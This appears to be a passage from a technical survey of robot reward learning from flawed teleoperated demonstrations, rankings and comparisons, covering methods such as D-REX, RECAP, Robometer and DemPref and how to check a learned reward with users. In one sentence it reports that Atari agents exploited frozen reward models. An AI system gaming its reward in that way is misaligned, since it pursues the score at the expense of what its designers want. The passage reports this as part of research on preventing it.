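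Having a person rank the demonstrations suits spoiled ones better than automatic labels do, because she can rank a clumsy motion last. But the ranking doesn't show how close is too close. Suppose she wants the robot to pass a box with a clearance of 1.6, but with the keyboard she only manages 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8. She ranks the closest pass first, and the reward model learns that closer is better. A robot that optimises this reward may hit the box, since no demonstration was too close. One comparison between a clearance of 1.6 and one of 0.5 would show that there is a limit.

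Ranking also takes human effort, which several methods try to avoid by making demonstrations worse on purpose. D-REX, from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then adds more and more random noise to the policy's actions. It ranks the resulting motions from least noise to most and trains a reward model on this ranking.

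*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) refined the idea with SSRR, a method that estimates how performance falls as noise increases instead of only ranking performance by noise level. Its learned reward correlated with the true reward at about 0.95, compared with about 0.75 for earlier work. Policies trained on this reward improved on the demonstration by about 200%, and a real table-tennis robot significantly outperformed the person who taught it (p < 0.05).

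These methods assume that more noise means worse performance. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that the damage depends on when the noise occurs. A twitch in free space does little harm, but during a grasp it can make the robot drop the object. They add that noise produces only some kinds of bad motion. They instead worsened the motions systematically and obtained rewards that matched the true one at least as well as SSRR's did. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also argues that performance may not fall steadily with noise in complex tasks. It criticises D-REX for starting with demonstrations of uniform quality and adding variety artificially, when real datasets already contain demonstrations from people with different levels of skill.

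An awkward interface also breaks the assumption that the demonstrator's own errors are a milder version of the noise added to find out what makes a motion worse. That assumption may be reasonable for hand tremor, but a keyboard that pushes every path wide doesn't behave like noise. What the robot learns about clearance then depends on how noise moves the arm rather than on what the person wants. Suppose the person wants a clearance of 1.6, the keyboard gives 2.5, and the robot has learned to copy it. If noise makes the gripper drift towards the box, to an average clearance of 1.2, the ranking favours more clearance and the learned reward may push the robot wider still. If noise makes it drift away, to an average of 4, the ranking favours less clearance, which happens to be right.

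### Robot policies that improve on teleoperated data

Much recent work starts with a large policy that already imitates teleoperated demonstrations and then improves it. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks.

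RECAP judges the demonstrations instead of accepting them all. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Each step has a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. The advantage of an action at time t is then

A = (sum of the rewards over the next N steps) + V(t + N) − V(t)

where V is the predicted sum of future rewards. Suppose the robot is 500 steps from success, so V is −500, and N is 50. If it makes normal progress, V rises to −450 and the advantage is −50 − 450 + 500 = 0. If the operator pauses for those 50 steps, V stays at −500 and the advantage is −50.

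The policy trains on all the data, with an extra text input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative. The researchers set the threshold so that only about 30% of the demonstration data counted as positive during the initial training. When the robot works on its own, the policy receives the positive marker and produces the kind of action that had that marker in training. Bad data is still useful because the policy learns from it what bad actions look like.

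The robot then practises each task. Human raters decide whether each attempt succeeded, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. The espresso task used 414 attempts without corrections and 429 with them. Compared with a policy already trained to imitate demonstrations of the same task, the policy after practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour on espresso and on folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

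In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, and it succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of practice. According to the main text, this result came from practice alone, without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for this experiment. The result still shows that people can change how a robot does a task by changing what counts as success. A designer could do the same with clearance if people can define it as a pass-or-fail criterion.

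RECAP can correct a pause or detour that adds time, but only relative to other attempts. If every operator takes the same detour, the value function's prediction already includes the delay, so the detour gets an advantage near zero. The robot can then find a faster way through its own practice, if it happens to try one. Favoring speed also works against people who want the robot to move slowly or keep its distance. RECAP cannot distinguish a detour caused by the interface from one the person chose, unless the raters make that distinction in the success label.

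RECAP also makes exceptions for data from people. It marks every demonstration as positive during the first training on a target task, and it always marks corrections as positive. Amin and colleagues note that this is reasonable only if experts always make good corrections, and acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. They don't report how hard the operators found the robot to control, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from removing interface errors.

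*ROVE* (2026) comes closer to that question. It fine-tuned a pretrained policy on teleoperated demonstrations of a humanoid robot, either by imitating them uniformly or by favouring actions that a value function rated highly. Favouring highly rated actions worked better, which the paper attributes to differences between operators and to the gap between their movements and the robot's. This explanation is inferred from how well the policies performed, rather than from a measurement of how much difficulty the operators had.

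*ROVE* also tests HG-DAgger, a baseline in which an operator takes over when the robot is about to fail and the policy learns to imitate the operator's corrections. It did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and its robot often hesitated. An operator who takes over mid-task may need a moment to get oriented, and a policy that imitates the takeover could learn this pause.

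Other methods turn takeovers into comparisons. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) marks the robot's last few actions before a takeover as undesirable. This assumes the operator reacted within that time, and it could mislabel harmless actions if she intervened late. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) shows the operator what the robot is about to do, so she can step in earlier. It pairs the movement the robot planned with the one she made from the same position, and trains the policy to prefer hers. With one type of policy, it matched or outperformed the methods it was compared with on the paper's tasks.

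These pairs rest on the same assumption as the automatic labels in the Atari experiments, because the human motion is always labeled as the better one. If the operator is right to reject the planned motion but steers clumsily, the policy learns to prefer the clumsy steering. She could avoid this by comparing two motions that the robot performs itself.

In *PrefPI* (2026), the policy produces a batch of motions, the user selects the ones she likes best, and the policy learns to generate motions more like those. Repeating this can lead to behaviour that the original policy couldn't produce, which a robot needs if its demonstrations all swing wide. If the first batch has clearances from 2.3 to 2.7, she can pick the motions with the smallest, and the next batch may reach 2.1. But she has to keep judging small differences, and progress stops if the batches stop varying.

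Software can also generate the comparisons. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) derives them from an estimate of task progress based on camera images. A baseline in its experiments uses labels computed from the benchmark's reward, with 1,000 per task on three tasks and 5,000 per task on the others. Few people would answer that many questions, but an automatic progress measure doesn't indicate which of two successful motions a particular person would prefer.

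### General reward models

A single reward model can also learn from many robots and tasks, so a designer doesn't have to start from nothing. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. It builds on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Given a written instruction and a video, it estimates how far the task has progressed in each frame and whether it has succeeded. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the instruction carried out better.

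The comparisons required no new human labels. The researchers made them in three ways:

- They paired a successful attempt with a failed one, or a more complete attempt with a less complete one.
- They paired a video that matched the instruction with a video of a different task.
- They played part of a successful video backwards and marked the result as worse.

They tested the model on 976 recordings, from three institutions, that were not in its training data. Kendall's tau measures how well the model ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, where 1 is a perfect order. The model scored 0.31 when it trained only on progress. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, even without examples of failure, and adding failed attempts as well raised it to 0.64.

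Ibarz and colleagues scored each clip separately and then compared the scores. With that approach, Robometer's tau was 0.33, about half its value when the network received both videos together.

The model was better at telling tasks apart than at judging quality. It chose correctly in 97.6% of pairs that showed different tasks and in 82.5% of pairs that showed the same task done once well and once badly. Small differences between two successful motions, such as a slightly wider path around a box, would probably be even harder to judge.

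Robometer's rewards were good enough to train real robots. A pretrained policy took a bowl from a dish rack and put it on the table in 20% of attempts. After about 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts (85%), compared with 11 of 20 (55%) with an earlier reward model. With so few attempts, chance could explain part of the difference. On a task with two stages, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with the earlier model. The policy needed a tiny fraction of the practice that the Atari agents needed, because it and the reward model had both already learned a lot from other data.

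Liang and colleagues also trained policies on a mixture of expert and noisy demonstrations of two tasks. With Robometer's rewards, average success was 2.4 times that of the best alternative. The result is encouraging for imperfect recordings, but the training labels rate how well an attempt went without recording why it went badly. For one simulated dataset, the researchers made the failures by adding random noise to successful demonstrations, which relies on the same assumption as D-REX about what errors look like.

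The researchers corrected one error that came from the operators. People often keep recording after the task is done, so the last frames show the robot idle or returning to its starting position. The researchers watched ten recordings from each source and marked where the task ended, typically 80% to 95% of the way through. Without this correction, the model would learn that a finished task was still incomplete.

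Pauses and detours in the middle of a demonstration are harder to remove. In training, the progress target rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a successful demonstration, even if the operator hesitated or took a detour. An overshoot followed by a reversal also counts as progress, although the backwards videos teach the model that reversing is bad. A clumsy success therefore receives the same final score as a smooth one.

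The model also takes only video as input, so it can't measure contact force or how secure a grasp is. It might give a perfect score to a robot that presses a pump to the right depth but far too hard.

Robometer predicts which motion carries out the instruction better, not which one the person teaching the robot prefers. Adding "keep well clear of the box" to the instruction might help. A designer could also fine-tune the model on the teacher's comparisons. Fine-tuning on 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections raised tau on that dataset from 0.44 to about 0.80, but it is unclear whether fifteen or even a hundred answers from one person would be enough to teach the model her preferences.

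## Checking the learned reward with the people who taught it

After a robot learns a reward from someone, the designer needs to know whether the reward reflects what that person wants. The usual measures are unreliable when the demonstrations are spoiled.

One common check is to hold back a few demonstrations and see how closely the robot matches them. Suppose a teacher wants the gripper to pass the box at a distance of 1.6, but her keyboard demonstrations average 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A robot that passes at 2.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25 against a held-back demonstration, while one that passes at 1.6, as she wants, has an error of 1.06. The check therefore gives a better score to the robot that copied the error introduced by the keyboard.

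Copying an error lowers the alignment score, but computing that score requires the true weights, which researchers know only for simulated people. The same limit applies to regret, the reward that the robot's motion loses compared with the best possible motion.

Studies with real people often avoid this problem by telling participants what to prefer. This tests whether people can teach the robot an assigned preference, but not whether it learns their own. Tung and colleagues told participants to prefer motions that didn't pass over electronics, then scored the learned reward against one that gave electronics twice the weight of path length. A participant who would accept a much longer path to protect a laptop would be counted as inaccurate. The researchers suggest that a few outliers came from people who didn't follow the instructions.

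A high alignment score doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In an invented example, the person's weights are −0.8 on distance from the goal and 0.5 on distance from the box, and the robot has learned −0.5 and 0.8. The alignment score is still 0.90.

| Scene and motion | Distance from goal | Distance from box | Reward under her weights | Reward under learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching scene, reach | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
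| Teaching scene, wait | 4 | 3 | −1.70 | 0.40 |
| Box moved, reach | 1 | 0.5 | −0.55 | −0.10 |
| Box moved, wait | 4 | 3 | −1.70 | 0.40 |

In the teaching scene, both sets of weights make the robot reach for the goal. When the box is closer to the robot's path, she still wants it to reach, but the learned weights make it wait. Weights that ignored the box would have a lower alignment score, 0.85, but would pick the right motion in both scenes.

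People may also prefer motion that has a lower task score. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animated clips of motion. When the clip with the higher true score looked clumsy or indirect, most of them preferred the other one. The screen showed each clip's score to help with close calls, so a designer who wants an independent judgement would need to hide it.

### A procedure for the check

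The designer can start by preparing about ten extra comparisons whose answers won't be used for learning. These should come from a fixed set, because questions chosen for information gain concentrate on whatever the learner is unsure about. Software can generate the set before the session, so the person doesn't have to wait.

Asking the teacher to compare some pairs again, with the order swapped, shows how consistent she is. If she gives the same answer on 82% of repeats, and her errors are independent, she picks her usual choice about 90% of the time. Even a perfect reward would then predict only about 90% of her answers. Ten answers can reveal only a large failure, since random guessing would get eight or more right about 5% of the time. Pooling results from several people gives more information.

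Held-back comparisons test the learned reward only on motions in the set, but an optimiser may find a high-scoring motion outside it. The Atari agents exploited frozen reward models this way. The robot should therefore use the learned reward to plan a motion in at least one changed scene. The designer should choose the scene before seeing what the robot does there, preferably one where different plausible weights lead to different motions, such as a scene with a box close to the direct path.

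The person then compares the resulting motion with at least one alternative, such as a motion learned from her demonstrations alone. She watches them without labels and in a varied order. The display may also affect her judgement. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) tested this for robot navigation by giving each participant the same 25 comparisons in virtual reality and in two flat-screen views. A designer could run a smaller check by having her answer two or three comparisons on a screen and then repeat them on the real arm.

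The demonstrator should judge separately whether the robot did the task and whether it did what she wanted. If a gripper stops at the right spot after skimming the box, she may answer yes to the first and no to the second. In that case, the learned reward probably has the wrong weights or is missing a feature.

If the teacher answers no to both questions, the reward may still be right, because the optimiser may have failed to find a good motion. The designer can check by calculating the learned reward of a motion the teacher likes in the same scene. If it scores higher than the robot's motion, the optimiser failed. If it scores lower, the reward is wrong, and a better optimiser would not help.

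### The DemPref user study

Palan and colleagues followed much of this procedure when they compared DemPref with IRL, though they don't report holding back any comparisons. Fifteen people, six of them with robotics experience, taught a Fetch arm to bring its gripper close to a goal while avoiding a box and staying low. Each person used both systems, and the researchers balanced which came first. IRL learned from five keyboard demonstrations, and DemPref from one demonstration and fifteen comparisons.

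The researchers then trained the robot in simulation on each learned reward and ran three motions per system on the real arm. The two test scenes both differed from the teaching scene. Participants rated whether the robot had accomplished the task, whether it had done what they wanted, whether the system was easy to use, and whether they would use it again. They also said which robot did the task better and which system they would prefer to use.

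People judged the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred the DemPref system (p = 0.0201 for each). If each person chose one system or the other, the researchers' test gives this p-value when 12 of 15 people choose DemPref. An exact test on the same split gives 0.035, and the 95% confidence interval for the share who favour DemPref runs from 52% to 96%. The result is therefore reasonable evidence of a preference, but leaves wide uncertainty about how common that preference is. Bıyık and colleagues report results from the same fifteen people, so their paper is not a replication.

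Despite their trouble with the keyboard, participants did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about the 45-second wait for each comparison. Over fifteen comparisons, they waited more than 11 minutes in a session of about 30 minutes. A shorter wait might have changed the rating.

The study gives weaker evidence on whether the robot had learned each person's own preferences. The researchers gave everyone the same three aims, so people could differ only in how they traded them off. Neither of the two comparison questions asked whether the robot did what the person wanted. The researchers also lowered the table to prevent collisions when they ran the learned motions. They told participants about this, but it probably made it harder to judge whether the gripper stayed low enough.

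### What the study does not separate

The study's results are consistent with comparisons having made up for poor keyboard control, but the two systems also differed in several other ways.

No group used comparisons alone, so the result may be due entirely to the fifteen answers. The single demonstration may have added nothing or even made the learned reward worse. In simulation, one demonstration reduced the number of comparisons needed on this task by about ten, but that demonstration came from an optimiser, not a person.

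No group used an easier interface, so we can't tell how much IRL would have improved with better demonstrations. IRL also received five demonstrations, while DemPref received one. If the keyboard distorted all five in the same way, the same error entered IRL's reward estimate five times.

The researchers chose these amounts so that a simulated person would get similarly close to the true reward with both systems. If an optimiser again produced the simulated demonstrations, five demonstrations from a person at a keyboard were less informative than five simulated ones. That would favour DemPref, although a designer who has to rely on keyboard demonstrations would face the same disadvantage.

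IRL might still have been too cautious around the obstacle in the changed scene if the demonstrations had been accurate. If they all came from a single scene, many different weights would explain them equally well. DemPref had less of this problem, perhaps because its comparisons included motions that nobody had demonstrated.

The missing normalising sum may also have contributed, if the IRL system used the same formula for demonstrations as DemPref.

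### A study that would separate the causes

Each participant would demonstrate the task both by keyboard and by moving the arm, and half would start with each method. The study by Vanc and colleagues suggests that this is practical even for beginners, since five of their eight participants had never guided a robot by hand. Participants would also follow a marked path with both interfaces, to confirm that moving the arm is more accurate for this task.

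The researchers would train five learners for each person. Two would use only demonstrations, with a different interface for each learner. Two would combine a demonstration from one interface with comparisons, and the fifth would use only comparisons. Each learner should get the same amount of the person's time, including waiting. Half of the participants would give all their demonstrations in one scene, and the other half would spread them over several.

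Everyone would then judge the learned motions, both in the teaching scene and in a changed one, without knowing which learner produced each motion. The table shows what each explanation of IRL's failure predicts.

| Cause of IRL's failure | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Keyboard errors | IRL improves when people move the arm by hand |
| Too little variety in the scenes | IRL fails in the changed scene with both interfaces, but improves with demonstrations from several scenes |
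| One error counted five times | IRL does better with one keyboard demonstration than with five |
| The missing normalising sum | IRL improves on the same recordings when the researchers restore the sum |

The last two tests require new calculations and more motions for people to judge, but no new teaching. More than one cause could matter. If the learner that uses only comparisons does as well as those that also use the demonstration, the demonstration wasn't worth collecting for this task.

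The study would also need more participants. If 80% of people prefer one system, an exact test has about a 65% chance of detecting this with 15 participants and about a 94% chance with 30. Finding out whether the preference depends on the interface would require even more participants.

### Later studies with combined feedback

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), Mehta and Losey had 15 people teach a Franka arm by hand. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep away from the person, and five to scoop and pour. Each person used four methods and gave each one six inputs. Mehta and Losey's method received two demonstrations, two comparisons and two corrections, made by pushing the arm to fix part of its motion. Behaviour cloning and a form of IRL received six demonstrations each, while the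 Atari method received two demonstrations and four comparisons.

The combined method had lower regret than IRL and the Atari method on all three tasks, but it significantly beat behaviour cloning only on keeping away from the person. People who watched the final motions rated the combined method as having learned the task better than any of the others. They also preferred using it to IRL and the Atari method, but did not significantly prefer it to behaviour cloning. The combined method and behaviour cloning took about 10 minutes, while IRL and the Atari method took more than 15. Mehta and Losey acknowledge that training time may have influenced people's preferences.

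The methods in the user study differed in how they learned as well as in the feedback they received, so the study can't show which kind of feedback helped. In simulation, the researchers varied the feedback and kept the method the same. All three kinds together worked best, and corrections alone did better than demonstrations with comparisons. The researchers think corrections did well because the person gives each one after seeing what the robot has learned so far.

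Their method assumes that a person's motion is better than small random variations on it, so it would treat a consistent detour as deliberate. Mehta and Losey describe a similar problem with someone who can't reach across a table and so always stops the arm short. They suggest that the person's comparisons may not share this bias, and leave identifying which kind of feedback is unreliable to future work.

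They also simulated 500 people teaching DemPref when it was given only two of the three features that mattered. The robot's performance got worse as it received more answers, because DemPref fit every choice using only those two features. A designer should therefore repeat the check after collecting more answers.

Merker and colleagues came closer to a design that separates causes, because each participant tried the corrected prior alone, the explanation alone, both, and neither. However, the researchers told participants the four aims and showed them three motions that scored well under the true reward, so the study measured how well people conveyed an assigned preference.

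Asking people which system they prefer does not replace showing them what it learned. In the study, people's rankings of the four conditions did not match how well the robot learned. The differences in rank were not significant (p = 0.231), and the corrected prior without an explanation had the worst average rank, even though the prior had clearly improved the learned reward. The study doesn't describe showing people the motions that each condition produced, so they may have ranked only the experience of answering questions.

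The questions themselves can show people what the robot has learned. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey choose each question Q to maximise

information gain(Q) + λ b(z)

z describes the behaviour the robot has learned, as the average and spread of each feature. b(z) is the probability that a person would assign to z after seeing the last few questions, and λ sets how much b(z) matters. The model assumes that people expect a question to vary the features the robot is unsure about and keep the others fixed. Two motions at different heights but with the same clearance would suggest that the robot is already sure about the clearance.

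Habibian and colleagues compared these revealing questions with ones chosen only for information gain. Ten people answered eight questions per task, then watched the motion the robot had learned. They said the motion matched their preferences about equally well with both methods (p = 0.233), but found the revealing questions easier to answer.

Another ten people taught a robot that the researchers had secretly prevented from learning which cup to pick up. The revealing questions helped these people identify the cup as the part the robot hadn't learned, but the ordinary questions left them unsure about everything, including what it had learned correctly. On a second task, the robot was usually ready after two to four questions. People who saw revealing questions typically stopped after about six, while those who saw ordinary ones answered all twelve.

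These participants gave no demonstrations, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice an error caused by keyboard control. They probably would in the box example, because a robot wrongly confident about a wide clearance would keep showing wide motions. But if both motions in a comparison have the same wide clearance, choosing between them can't correct it. The person also needs a way to reject both, after which the robot can show a wide path and a tight one to compare.
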